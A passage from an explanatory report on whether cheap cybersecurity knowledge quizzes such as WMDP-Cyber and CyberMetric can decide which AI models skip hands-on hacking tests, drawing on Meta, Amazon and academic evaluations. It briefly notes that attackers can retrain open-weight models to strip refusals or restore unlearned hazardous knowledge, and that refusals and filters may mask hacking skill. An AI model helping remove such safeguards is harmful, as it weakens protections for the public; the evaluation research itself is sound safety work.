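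Taking the most likely letter gives the model no chance to reason before it answers. This probably matters a lot for the questions about code, where a person would work through the program line by line. Developers still use both methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Kimi K3, a Chinese model, 77% on the 408 WMDP chemistry questions, based on the most likely letter. SpaceXAI reports 85.3% on WMDP's chemistry part for Grok 4.6, run with high reasoning effort. These figures don't show how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the method.

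If the model does write out its answer, the scoring program has to find the letter in the text. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Knowledge with Cisco Certificates*, Keppler, Kunz and colleagues gave 2024 models practice questions for networking exams. In one setup they allowed ten tokens per answer, and they didn't ask again if the program found no letter. A model that began with an explanation could reach the limit before giving its choice.

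The wording of the prompt and the order of the options can raise or lower a score. Keppler and colleagues ran each exam five times with the options shuffled, and reported the lowest and highest results. For a screen, it makes sense to try several formats, with and without reasoning, and keep the highest score. This will sometimes flag a weak model by luck, but a capable model is much less likely to be excused from hands-on tests because of a badly chosen prompt.

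### Errors that raise a score

WMDP has been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on its questions and answers. If a model has memorised them, its score will overstate its knowledge. Keppler and colleagues found signs of this with the 100 computer security questions in MMLU, which are also public. Mistral Large 2, Qwen 2 and Phi-3 did better on these than their results on the less familiar Cisco questions would suggest. The evidence is indirect because the developers hadn't disclosed their training data, and the two sets also differ in subject and difficulty.

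The wording of the options may also reveal the answer to some questions. The right option might be longer or more precise than the others, or the other three might be implausible. An evaluator can measure this by showing a model the four options without the question. If the model scores well above 25%, it is using clues in the wording or remembering the test.

Ordinary programming skill also raises scores, because hundreds of WMDP-Cyber questions involve reading code, and a good programmer could answer some of them without security training. This is reasonable, since reading code is a large part of finding flaws in it.

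An inflated score usually leads only to an unnecessary agentic test, but it can do more harm when evaluators use it to choose the cut-off. Suppose every dangerous model so far has scored above 75%, so they set the cut-off at 70%. If leaked questions had added ten points to those scores, a later model with the same abilities, whose developer had kept WMDP out of its training data, might score 66% and be excused from the agentic test.

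### Does hacking require the knowledge?

Knowledge is a prerequisite for hacking only if an attack at the relevant level depends on the kind of facts the WMDP-Cyber questions cover, and the model has no other way to get those facts during the attack.

The second condition is hard to meet because WMDP-Cyber is a closed-book exam, whereas an agent can often look things up. It may be able to search the web, and even in a sealed sandbox it can usually read the manuals that come with the tools. It can also run programs, so a model that is bad at decoding a network packet on its own can use software to decode it, and a model that can't predict what a short function will do can run it.

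*The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* sorted 345 topics into facts to memorise (such as the status codes that web servers send), concepts to understand (such as how encrypted connections work), and procedures that take practice (such as using the packet analyser Wireshark). The 12 models in the study had notable gaps in procedures, especially specialised tools and uncommon commands, which are also among the easiest things to look up.

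The researchers then gave the models the knowledge they were missing and had them retry questions from three other security benchmarks. This corrected up to 84% of the wrong answers. The missing knowledge therefore mattered, which supports Li and colleagues, but the models could use it as soon as someone supplied it. The experiment was easier than real use because the researchers had already worked out what each model was missing. An agent has to notice for itself that it doesn't know something and then find the right page. That requires some grasp of the concepts, and a model scoring close to 25% may not have enough to search sensibly.

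A weaker but still useful argument for the screen is that models that have learned a lot about computers in training tend to both know security facts and write good code, so a low score may indicate general weakness. The lung-clot checklist uses age in a similar way, since people under 50 can have clots but have them less often. A marker like this can be reliable for years and then fail when a new kind of case appears.

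Li and colleagues developed a method for removing hazardous knowledge from models and used it to cut Mixtral-8x7B's WMDP-Cyber score from 52.0% to 30.8%. The model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell only from 68.2% to 67.1%. On a screen using the WMDP-Cyber score, the altered model would count as nearly ignorant of security, although most of its general ability was intact. The researchers didn't test whether the model had become worse at hacking, which would have directly tested whether hacking requires the removed knowledge. In a separate experiment with Mistral-7B, further training on security text restored the lost score, so an open-weight model's low score may last only until someone retrains it.

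The newest scores also suggest that security knowledge and hacking skill can change independently. The WMDP-Cyber score rose by almost seven points between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. On CyberGym, where models reproduce known flaws in real software, SpaceXAI reports 79.0% for Grok 4.5 and 79.7% for Grok 4.6. On CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications, the score rose from 35.2% to 39.8%. Both models score far too high on WMDP-Cyber for any sensible screen to exempt them from hands-on tests, so this comparison can't show what happens at low scores.

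*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends question sets for tracking a model during development, but cautions that question sets alone may not reflect an attacker's more advanced skills. Evaluators can check the claim that knowledge is a prerequisite by looking for a model that scores poorly on knowledge questions but well in hands-on tests. Meta's report on its Code World Model, which was trained with a focus on code, contains a possible counterexample.

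## Meta's Code World Model report: the lowest knowledge score and the most challenges solved

The possible counterexample is gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Meta compared it with its own Code World Model (CWM), a fairly small model for writing and reasoning about code. gpt-oss-120b had the lowest score of four open-weight models on the WMDP-Cyber questions, but it solved the most challenges in Cybench, a hands-on hacking test.

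The other two models were Llama 4 Maverick, also from Meta, and the Chinese model Qwen3-Coder. Meta dated the report May 2026 but cites web pages it last accessed in September 2025, so the tests may be from that year. All four models are well behind today's leaders, but they are useful here because Meta gave each of them both kinds of test, whatever it scored on the knowledge test.

### How Meta tested the models

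Meta's agent had only two tools, Bash (a standard command line) and Python. Each model got ten attempts of up to 15 minutes at each challenge. Meta counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, reasoning that real attackers can also try many times. It chose the 15-minute limit because successful attempts usually finished well before then.

Cybench (*Cybench*, 2024) has 40 challenges from four professional hacking competitions. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by subject. Sixteen are about breaking encryption, eight about attacking websites, and six about working out what a compiled program does. Four involve forensics, such as finding hidden data in files, and four are miscellaneous. Only two are about exploiting flaws in compiled programs. Cybench can guide a model through each challenge in smaller steps, but Meta used the harder mode without that guidance.

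Meta also wrote 12 private challenges on exploiting compiled programs: five easy, five medium and two hard. The model had to find a flaw and use it, usually to run its own code on a remote machine.

The last test used ten machines from Hack The Box, an online platform where people practise breaking into systems. Meta gave the models a lot of help, describing the target, its types of flaw and the intermediate steps. If a model failed a step, Meta supplied the correct result and let it go on to the next one.

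| | WMDP-Cyber score | Cybench challenges solved (of 40) | Native exploits completed (of 12) | Hack The Box machines compromised (of 10) | Hack The Box steps completed, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% ± 2.0 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% ± 2.1 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 53.7% |
| CWM | 63.6% ± 2.2 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 41.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% ± 2.1 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 41.9% |

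### What a 62.5% cut-off would have done

A cut-off of 62.5% would have sent Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and CWM to the hands-on tests and exempted gpt-oss-120b, the best of the four on Cybench. A cut-off of 60% would have exempted none of them, so the screen would not have reduced the amount of hands-on testing.

A rank correlation shows how closely two tests agree on the order of the models. It is +1 if the orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. On WMDP-Cyber, counting up from the lowest score, Llama 4 Maverick ranks 4, Qwen3-Coder 3, CWM 2 and gpt-oss-120b 1. On Cybench, in the same order, the ranks are 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4, because the two tied models share the average of ranks 2 and 3. Subtracting the average rank of 2.5 from each figure, multiplying the pairs and scaling the total gives:

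rank correlation = (1.5 × −1.5 + 0.5 × 0 + −0.5 × 0 + −1.5 × 1.5) ÷ √(5 × 4.5) = −4.5 ÷ 4.74 = −0.95

Apart from the tie, Cybench ranks the models in the opposite order to the knowledge test. The reversal is weaker for the native exploits, where the same calculation gives about −0.45 and the models differ by a single challenge. For the average share of Hack The Box steps completed, it gives +0.8, so models with higher knowledge scores tended to complete more steps.

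The help Meta gave the models may partly explain the Hack The Box result. When a model is told what kind of flaw to look for and given the answer to each step it fails, the task is closer to an exam than to a full attack. If so, knowledge questions could predict success on short, guided steps better than success on a whole challenge. This is only a guess, because it rests on four models.

### Could chance explain the reversal?

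The difference on Cybench is small. Llama 4 Maverick solved 17.5% of the challenges and gpt-oss-120b solved 27.5%. If the two results were independent samples, the 95% margin of error on that ten-point gap would be about 18 points either way. The models faced the same challenges, which could make the comparison more precise, but the evidence is weak even in the most favourable case, where gpt-oss-120b solved all seven of Llama 4 Maverick's challenges and four more. If each of those four had been equally likely to go to either model, the same model would have got all four one time in eight.

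Four models can easily produce a correlation of −0.95 by chance. With two of them tied, there are only 12 ways to assign the Cybench ranks. If knowledge had nothing to do with Cybench results, the most extreme reversal would still occur one time in 12.

The knowledge scores are more precise. The nine-point gap between Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b is much larger than the margins of error. But CWM and gpt-oss-120b are only 2.2 points apart, and a cut-off of 62.5% lies inside both models' confidence intervals. On a new set of equally hard questions, each of these two models would have about a 15% chance of scoring on the other side of the cut-off.

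The data show that a model can score nine points lower on WMDP-Cyber with no sign of doing worse on Cybench, but they don't establish that gpt-oss-120b is better at hacking.

Refusals don't explain the low knowledge score. gpt-oss-120b refused only 0.45% of the WMDP-Cyber questions, and answering all of those correctly would have raised its score to about 61.9%, still below the cut-off. Refusals may have affected its Cybench result more. Meta saw several "soft refusals", in which the model described a general strategy for a challenge without carrying it out. If it could have solved some of these challenges, its true lead on Cybench is larger than the table shows. Meta didn't retrain the models to remove such behaviour, although an attacker can do so with an open-weight model.

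The two tests also cover different subjects. WMDP-Cyber focuses on finding and exploiting flaws, while 40% of the Cybench challenges are about encryption and may reward mathematical reasoning. Meta ran gpt-oss-120b at its high reasoning setting, which may have helped it more with these challenges than with recalling facts. The models might have ranked differently on a different mix of challenges.

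### Sensitivity when no model is dangerous

Whether a 62.5% cut-off would have missed a dangerous model depends on the level of danger, and Meta defines two levels. A model reaches Cyber 1 if it can break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. It reaches Cyber 2 if it can find critical unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software and exploit them reliably before defenders can fix them. None of the four models could fully compromise a Hack The Box machine, even with help, and they completed only one or two of the easy native exploits. Meta concluded that CWM posed a "moderate" risk, its term for a model that doesn't add meaningfully to the dangers of models already available.

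If none of the four models is dangerous, the study can't measure the screen's sensitivity, because there was no dangerous model to flag or miss. Exempting gpt-oss-120b would have been the right decision at Meta's levels. Specificity would be 25%, since the 62.5% cut-off exempted one of the four harmless models.

With a lower danger level, some models in the sample would count as dangerous, but the answer would then depend almost entirely on where the level is set. In Meta's results, gpt-oss-120b solved nine easy Cybench challenges, two medium ones and no hard ones, while each of the other models solved one hard challenge. The danger levels below are only illustrative, since nobody would call a model dangerous for solving 11 challenges.

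| A model is "dangerous" if it | Dangerous models | Flagged at 62.5% | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| reaches Cyber 1 or Cyber 2 | none | none | undefined |
| solves at least 11 Cybench challenges | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| solves at least 10 Cybench challenges | Qwen3-Coder, CWM, gpt-oss-120b | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| solves a hard Cybench challenge | Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder, CWM | 3 of 3 | 100% |

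The same cut-off can miss every dangerous model or none, depending on how "dangerous" is defined. Even the 67% has a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 99%. The 100% also depends on gpt-oss-120b failing the hard challenges, and Meta thinks soft refusals may have contributed to that failure.

Meta acknowledges that its hands-on tests may have underestimated the models. The agent had only basic tools, and the tests didn't include a realistic company network with defenders. An attacker with better tools might get more out of any of the four models, and some might improve more than others. The hands-on tests, which are the reference standard here, could therefore have ranked the models in the wrong order.

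### How hacking skill can improve without more security knowledge

Even if chance produced Meta's result, a model could plausibly score lower than another on a knowledge test and still solve more hacking challenges, because knowing what to do is only part of solving one. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, examined records of models attempting such challenges in earlier experiments. In many failed attempts, the model wrote a script that needed a missing Python library and couldn't install it. In others, it had everything it needed but couldn't fix the errors in its own script. In one challenge on RSA, an encryption method, the model correctly saw that it had to factorise a large number, but it tried to compute the factors instead of looking them up in an online database, and ran out of time. That model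 would probably have answered a multiple-choice question about attacking RSA correctly.

Ji and colleagues also wrote 1,996 multiple-choice questions from competitors' accounts of how they had solved challenges, then asked the same questions without the options. Llama-3-70b slightly outscored GPT-4-Turbo on multiple choice, 86.5% to 85.9%, but scored 36.8% without the options, compared with GPT-4-Turbo's 51.9%. The ranking of two models can therefore depend on the question format, even when neither test involves using tools. These models are old, but multiple-choice options can still hide how well a model comes up with the right idea on its own.

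Five undergraduates who take part in hacking competitions also answered a sample of the questions. They averaged 63% on multiple choice, well below the score of every model in the study, so a cut-off of 65% would have excused them from a hands-on test. Ji and colleagues note that human players often search the web or their own notes for details they can't remember.

Better software around a model can have the same effect. Ji and colleagues built an agent that searches a store of hacking knowledge and has more convenient tools. It raised the number of challenges solved in InterCode-CTF, a set written for high-school students, from 39 to 73 out of 100. The agent required no retraining, so a model's closed-book score would stay the same. An evaluator who exempts a model because of that score is also guessing how the model would perform in any agent someone might later build around it.

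Developers can also train a model to work better as an agent by using transcripts of another model's successful attempts, which contain that model's reasoning, its commands and the computer's replies. The model being trained learns to produce the next step at each point, so it practices choosing a tool, reading an error message and trying something else. This training can help it through a long task without teaching it many facts of the kind WMDP-Cyber tests.

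### Small models trained on hacking transcripts

Two projects from 2025 show how much this training can help. For Cyber-Zero, Zhuo and colleagues started with 6,188 accounts in which competitors explained how they had solved challenges. One language model played the competitor and another simulated the computer. The second model was given the written solution so that it could reply realistically and occasionally give a hint. This produced 9,464 transcripts without anyone having to rebuild the original challenges.

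In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), the same research group used real environments instead. They set up 658 working challenges, let two models attempt them, and kept 486 successful transcripts. They sometimes gave the models a written solution as a hint, but removed these hints from the transcripts before training.

Both projects trained Qwen3 models of three sizes and tested them on 323 other challenges, including the 40 in Cybench. The table gives the share solved, counting each attempt separately.

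| Model | All 323: before training | All 323: after Cyber-Zero | All 323: after CTF-Dojo | Cybench: before training | Cybench: after Cyber-Zero | Cybench: after CTF-Dojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 23.2% | 18.9% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1% | 29.1% | 25.7% | 12.5% | 20.0% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.0% | 33.4% | 31.9% | 5.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

For Qwen3-32B, Cyber-Zero raised the total number of challenges solved from about 71 to 108, and CTF-Dojo raised it to 103. Those gains are too large to attribute to chance. On Cybench alone, the gain was only from two challenges to seven.

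Qwen3-8B with Cyber-Zero training solved slightly more challenges than Qwen3-32B without it. Larger models in a family usually know more facts, so the 32B model would probably still have scored higher on a knowledge test. An evaluator who set the cut-off using ordinary Qwen3 models could have exempted the trained 8B model from hands-on tests while testing a larger model that was no better at hacking.

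This remains an inference because neither project reports knowledge scores before and after training. Both papers say that multiple-choice sets offer limited insight, partly because the results depend so much on the wording of the prompt. *Cyber-Zero* is also an imperfect test of whether skill can grow without knowledge, because thousands of transcripts based on written solutions could teach a model new attack techniques and might raise its WMDP-Cyber score. CTF-Dojo is better evidence because its 486 transcripts of 274 challenges could teach far fewer new facts.

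Practice with tools is not enough to make a model good at hacking. Zhuo and colleagues also tested SWE-agent-LM, which other researchers had trained to fix software over many steps. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 12.7% of the hacking challenges, while a general model of the same size and family solved 23.2%. A smaller version solved none, mostly because it couldn't follow the test's instructions. After Cyber-Zero training, the larger version solved 26.3% and the smaller one 16.7%. An evaluator who had tested only the original smaller version would have badly underestimated how easily someone could turn it into a hacking agent.

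Knowledge that fits the task also helps. In a separate experiment with CTF-Dojo, researchers let models read a written solution to each challenge when one was available. Qwen3-14B went from solving 12.9% of challenges to 21.1%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 36.2% to 46.4%. Such solutions are much more specific than general security knowledge, and both models still failed more than half of the challenges.

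### Small models trained on security text

Training on security text could have the opposite effect, raising knowledge scores without improving hacking. Cisco researchers made Foundation-Sec-8B by training Llama 3.1-8B further on about five billion tokens of such text. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) compares the two models.

| Test | Llama 3.1-8B | Foundation-Sec-8B |
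|---|---|---|
| CTIBench, multiple-choice questions on cyber threats | 62.3% | 66.2% |
| CTIBench, matching a flaw to its underlying cause | 63.0% | 72.0% |
| CyberMetric, 500 questions | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| SecBench, 600 questions | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 61.7% | 59.3% |

The result depends heavily on the question set. Training improved Foundation-Sec-8B's scores on both CTIBench tests, but not on CyberMetric, and slightly lowered its score on SecBench. With a 65% cut-off on the CTIBench questions, the model would have been exempt from testing before the training but not after it. With any cut-off on CyberMetric, the decision would have been the same before and after.

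The researchers chose only question and classification tests because they wanted to measure knowledge, and because models at this stage of training often fail to follow instructions. Cisco later made versions that can follow instructions. The tests in the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) cover security knowledge and general ability, but not agentic hacking.

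The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports that a newer version, which reasons before it answers, scored 69.1% on the CTIBench questions. gpt-oss-120b, which came last in Meta's knowledge test, scored only 2.3 points higher, at 71.4%, despite being about 15 times larger. With a cut-off of 70%, the specialised model would narrowly be excused from the hands-on test. Without an agentic result, nobody can tell whether excusing it would be a mistake.

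### Both kinds of score on the same models

Researchers who specialise a model tend to measure what they trained it to do. *Pentest-R1* (2025) uses two hands-on benchmarks to evaluate a small model trained to break into systems. *RedSage* (2026), about a model trained on security material, notes that most benchmarks cover either knowledge or its application.

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, by Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), is an exception because it reports both kinds of test for several models. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, and two of the models, alias0 and alias1, are the company's own. The company describes alias1 as the version with better reasoning. SecEval is another multiple-choice test, and the cyber ranges are simulated networks.

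| Model | SecEval | CyberMetric | Cybench | Cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias0 | 78% | 88% | 14% | 30% |
| alias1 | 72% | 89% | 31% | 50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 71% | 88% | 10% | not reported |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 87% | 28% | 60% |

From alias0 to alias1, the SecEval score fell by six points while the Cybench score more than doubled. SecEval has over 2,000 questions, so sampling error probably doesn't explain the fall. The Cybench gain is less certain because it amounts to about six more challenges out of 35. The CyberMetric score rose by a point, so alias1 may not have lost much knowledge overall and may just have handled SecEval's format worse.

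GPT-5 is closer to the case that worries an evaluator, because it had the lowest score of the four on both question sets but came second on Cybench and first on the cyber ranges. A SecEval cut-off of 70.5% would have exempted only GPT-5 from hands-on tests. As with gpt-oss-120b, the gap to the next model is too small to trust, and a few different answers could have exempted Qwen3-32B instead.

These four models don't repeat Meta's near-perfect reversal. The rank correlation with Cybench is zero for SecEval and about +0.3 for CyberMetric. All four models score within two points of each other on CyberMetric, but their Cybench scores range from 10% to 31%. No CyberMetric cut-off could separate the models that do better on Cybench from those that do worse.

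The number of attempts and the choice of challenges also vary between studies, so an evaluator can't safely combine their results. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues used 35 Cybench challenges, *Beyond Success Rate* used 39 and Meta used all 40. CTF-Dojo reports that Qwen3-Coder solved 10% when each attempt counted separately. Meta's figure was 25%, but it allowed ten attempts and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded.

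A cleaner test would compare one model with itself, changing only its hands-on training. An evaluator could run WMDP-Cyber on Qwen3-32B before and after training it on the 486 CTF-Dojo transcripts. The hacking results already exist, and running the questions would take only hours. If the knowledge score barely changed while the share of challenges solved rose from 22% to 32%, a cut-off chosen on the original model would be unsafe for the trained one.

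## Amazon's Nova reports: high knowledge scores and few challenges solved

A screen can also fail in the opposite way, by flagging models that are weak at hacking along with strong ones. For example, the three models in Amazon's two published Nova safety assessments scored high on security knowledge tests but solved very few of the 40 Cybench challenges that Meta also used.

### What Amazon tested

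Under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, a model crosses the critical threshold for hacking if it enables a non-expert to find and exploit high-value flaws beyond what existing public tools and research allow. Both Nova assessments combined knowledge questions, Cybench and work by human experts.

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) compares Premier with the earlier Nova Pro. Premier did clearly better on public security questions but no better on Cybench. Amazon's security teams then tried to get Premier to write malware that evades detection and to find flaws in old, unpatched versions of open-source software. They judged the model below the threshold, citing its refusals and the content filters around it.

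*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) names three question sets: CyberMetric, SECURE and CTIBench. SECURE focuses on industrial control systems, according to *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026). Its multiple-choice parts cover attack techniques, types of software weakness and known flaws. CTIBench covers threat intelligence, with tasks such as matching a reported flaw to its underlying cause. Nova 2.0 Lite scored over 85% on CyberMetric and on SECURE's questions about types of weakness, taking the best result from three reasoning settings.

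The Cybench results were much lower, even in the guided mode that Meta didn't use.

| Model | Cybench, unguided | Cybench, guided |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 2.5% (1 of 40) | 7.5% (3 of 40) |
| Nova Premier | 2.5% (1 of 40) | 7.5% (3 of 40) |
| Nova 2.0 Lite | 10% (4 of 40) | 15% (6 of 40) |

The text of the 2026 report gives Lite's improvement as 7.5%, but the chart shows an improvement of 7.5 percentage points, or three more challenges, in both modes. Lite solved four times as many challenges as the earlier models unguided and twice as many guided. The improvement was mostly on easy challenges, and it could be luck. Even if Lite also solved the one challenge that Premier solved unguided, two equally capable models would differ this much, with all three extra challenges going to the same model, one time in four.

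Amazon's experts also tested Lite on Hack The Box, first letting it work alone, then giving it more context where it had failed, and finally working alongside it. They found only a marginal improvement, in cloud security, and judged that the model had not crossed the threshold.

The low Cybench scores may partly reflect safeguards. In one challenge, Premier worked out how to abuse a Python format for saving data, but a content filter stopped it before it wrote the attack. In others, it described a sound method but never carried it out. Krishna and colleagues attribute much of this to safety training, but a model that lacked the skill could have stopped at the same point. METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed Premier's tests on AI research and recommended repeating some of them with the safeguards off. Doing the same for the hacking tests would help show whether safeguards or a lack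 of skill caused the low scores.

### A screen that flags every model

Amazon plotted the earlier models' knowledge scores without giving the numbers, but said Lite performed as well as them or slightly better on CyberMetric and the SECURE weakness questions. A cut-off of 80% would therefore probably have flagged all three models.

A much higher cut-off would be hard to justify. In CAIBench (Sanz-Gómez and colleagues), GPT-5 scored 87% on CyberMetric and completed 60% of the simulated-network exercises. To be sure of flagging a model like GPT-5, an evaluator would need a cut-off below 87%, or about 83% after allowing for the three or four points by which CyberMetric scores can vary between runs. Lite would still score above that.

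If Amazon's judgements are right and Pro was no more dangerous than its successors, all three models were harmless by Amazon's standard. The screen would have excused none of them from hands-on tests, so its specificity in this sample would be zero. But with only three models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to about 71%, which is too wide to settle the matter. Like Meta's four models, these three provide no estimate of the screen's sensitivity.

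Low specificity removes the savings, as a short calculation shows. If *p* is the share of models that are dangerous:

share exempted = (1 − *p*) × specificity + *p* × false-negative rate

When specificity is zero, the first term is zero, so only dangerous models that the screen misses can skip the hands-on test. If the screen misses none, every model has to take the test.

### What the gap in percentages means

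Sanz-Gómez and colleagues report a similar pattern across several models. Most scores on their knowledge tests were between 70% and 89%, but the best model solved only 46% of Cybench, and alias1, a model from their own company, solved 6 of 27 robot-hacking challenges.

They also report that models won 20% to 40% of attack-and-defence contests, in which two models each protect a set of machines while attacking the other's. GPT-5 beat alias1 on four machines, lost on two and drew on four, so its 40% win rate depends on the opponent. Draws don't count as wins, so two highly skilled hackers could draw every contest and both score zero.

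Even the Cybench figures can't be compared directly with the knowledge scores, because a test's writers choose how hard it is. On an easier set of 23 hacking challenges, the same study's models solved between 45% and 75%. A model that scores 88% on a quiz and 10% on Cybench isn't necessarily better at answering questions than at hacking. A quiz is useful as a screen only if models with higher scores are more likely to be dangerous, and the CyberMetric scores in CAIBench are too close together to show that.

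### How saturation weakens the screen

A test is saturated when it can no longer separate the models an evaluator cares about. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, stress that saturation depends on which models are being compared and can occur at scores well below 100%. They cite a study that rated 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks, not limited to security, as highly or very highly saturated.

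In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran eight security question sets on ten models and corrected faults in how the sets are administered. After these corrections, scores on one of the sets, CyberMetric, ranged from 85.2% for Foundation-Sec-8B, Cisco's small security model, to 96.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A cut-off of 85% would flag all ten models. The top four scored within one point of each other, which is less than the margin of error of almost two points either way for scores that high on 500 questions.

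An invented example shows the effect on a screen. Suppose harmless models average 60% on a question set, dangerous ones average 80%, and scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points. Years later, both groups have learned most of the answers. Harmless models now average 92% and dangerous ones 94%, with a standard deviation of 2 points in each group. The last two rows assume 100 models, 10 of them dangerous.

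| | Original set | Saturated, same sensitivity | Saturated, same specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 66.8% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 95% | 56% |
| Specificity | 80% | 26% | 80% |
| Negative likelihood ratio | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Models exempted | 73 | 24 | 77 |
| Dangerous models among them, on average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 |

The gap between the two averages has shrunk from two and a half standard deviations to one. To keep catching 95% of dangerous models, an evaluator must accept a specificity of 26%, which eliminates two-thirds of the savings. Raising the cut-off by three points restores the savings, but the screen then misses nearly half of the dangerous models.

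In CAIBench, raising the CyberMetric cut-off from 85% to 87.5% would have exempted only GPT-5, the strongest model on the simulated networks.

Running more question sets may not help much either. When Berriche and colleagues analysed ten models' scores on 23 tasks, a single factor accounted for 95% of the variation, so averaging several sets mostly measures the same general ability repeatedly.

### Harder questions

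The obvious remedy is to replace the easy questions. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) found that even smaller models got nearly all the easy and medium questions right on an 80-question version of CyberMetric. Keppler and colleagues then built a harder test from 437 questions used to prepare for professional certificates, dropping about half because at least two of three small models could answer them.

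Harder questions seem to widen the gaps between models' scores again. Ministral 3B's average fell from 62% to 18%, while the best models lost much less, but a large fall was almost guaranteed because Ministral was one of the three models used to choose the questions. Qwen2.5 7B is a fairer example because it played no part in the selection, and its average fell by 25 points.

A wider spread of scores is useful only if models that are better at hacking score higher. The hardest certificate questions in the study were about configuring products from Fortinet, a security company, and no model scored above 62.4% on them. A 65% cut-off on those questions would have exempted every model tested, including GPT-5, from hands-on tests. Configuring these products takes skill, but most attacks don't depend on knowing one company's menus and commands.

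CTIBench has the same problem, although it is far from saturated. The ten models that Berriche and colleagues tested scored between 45% and 84% on its multiple-choice questions, but some of its difficulty comes from details an attacker could look up or ignore. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *CTIBench* results, none of five older models could give the code number that a public catalogue assigns to a technique called System Information Discovery. When Sanz-Gómez and colleagues tested five models on matching flaws to their causes, GPT-5 scored lowest, at 61%, and alias0 scored 74%. Yet GPT-5 solved twice the share of Cybench challenges that alias0 solved.

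Hands-on tests saturate too. According to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every Cybench task. Cybench could still separate the three Nova models from much stronger ones, but it can't rank models that solve every task. An evaluator would need a harder reference standard to check how well a screen works on those models.

### When a low score is probably a mistake

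When nearly every modern model scores above 85%, a very low score is suspect. CyberMetric's original prompt contains a placeholder showing where the answer should go. In the audit by Berriche and colleagues, four of the ten models either copied the placeholder or returned nothing, and all four scored below 20%. With the placeholder removed and the other settings standardised, they scored between 85% and 95%. A 60% cut-off on the original scores would have exempted only those four models from hands-on tests, in each case because of a formatting fault.

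A similar error affected GPT-5.4's score on another question set, SecEval. The test allowed five tokens for each answer, but the service running the model required a limit of at least 16 and rejected every request. The scoring program picked stray letters out of the error messages and gave the model 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

Evaluators can easily catch these faults by reading a few of the model's answers before granting an exemption. This takes very little effort compared with a hacking test, and it matters more as a question set saturates, because fewer models would then score so low for lack of knowledge.

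### Why evaluators still run these tests

Question sets can be worth running even when they don't exempt any model from hands-on tests. Krishna and colleagues value them because they are standardised and reproducible, and because they measure how well a model might serve as an "expert assistant". That role matters because Amazon's threshold is about helping a non-expert. A person who can type commands but doesn't know which flaw to look for might benefit from a knowledgeable model, even one that performs poorly as an agent. Question sets can measure that knowledge, but finding out whether it helps people requires tests with human users.

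Because the questions cost little to run, developers can also repeat them throughout training. A sudden rise in score could show that new training data contains a lot of security material, and prompt developers to run a hacking test early. The rise has to be larger than chance would produce. For two versions of a model scoring around 70% on 500 questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 5.7 points if the two results are independent. On 10,000 questions it is about 1.3 points. Scores also need room to rise, and the best models already score too high on CyberMetric for that. A sudden fall may mean that the model is refusing questions or that the test is broken.

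The Nova results suggest that such an alarm would be unreliable in both directions. From Pro to Premier, knowledge scores rose but the number of Cybench challenges solved stayed the same, so an alarm based on those scores might have triggered an extra test. From Premier to Lite, scores on the general knowledge sets barely changed while the number of unguided challenges solved rose from one to four, so the alarm might not have triggered a test.

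The second error could become more common as developers train models to act as agents. Ergo, a model Amazon released in December for anyone to download, is designed for software development and agentic work (Amazon, 2026). A rise in the knowledge score is a good reason to run a hacking test sooner, but developers would have poor grounds for cancelling the test just because the score stayed flat.

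## PACE: predicting agentic scores from selected cheap questions

WMDP-Cyber and CyberMetric contain questions chosen for the subjects they cover. An evaluator who only wants to forecast hands-on results could instead take a large pool of cheap questions on any subject and keep those whose answers track agentic scores most closely. Song and colleagues built a method that does this, called PACE (Proxy for Agentic Capability Evaluation). Their results are the strongest evidence so far that cheap questions can forecast agentic scores, although none of the four agentic tests they used involves hacking.

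### How PACE makes a prediction

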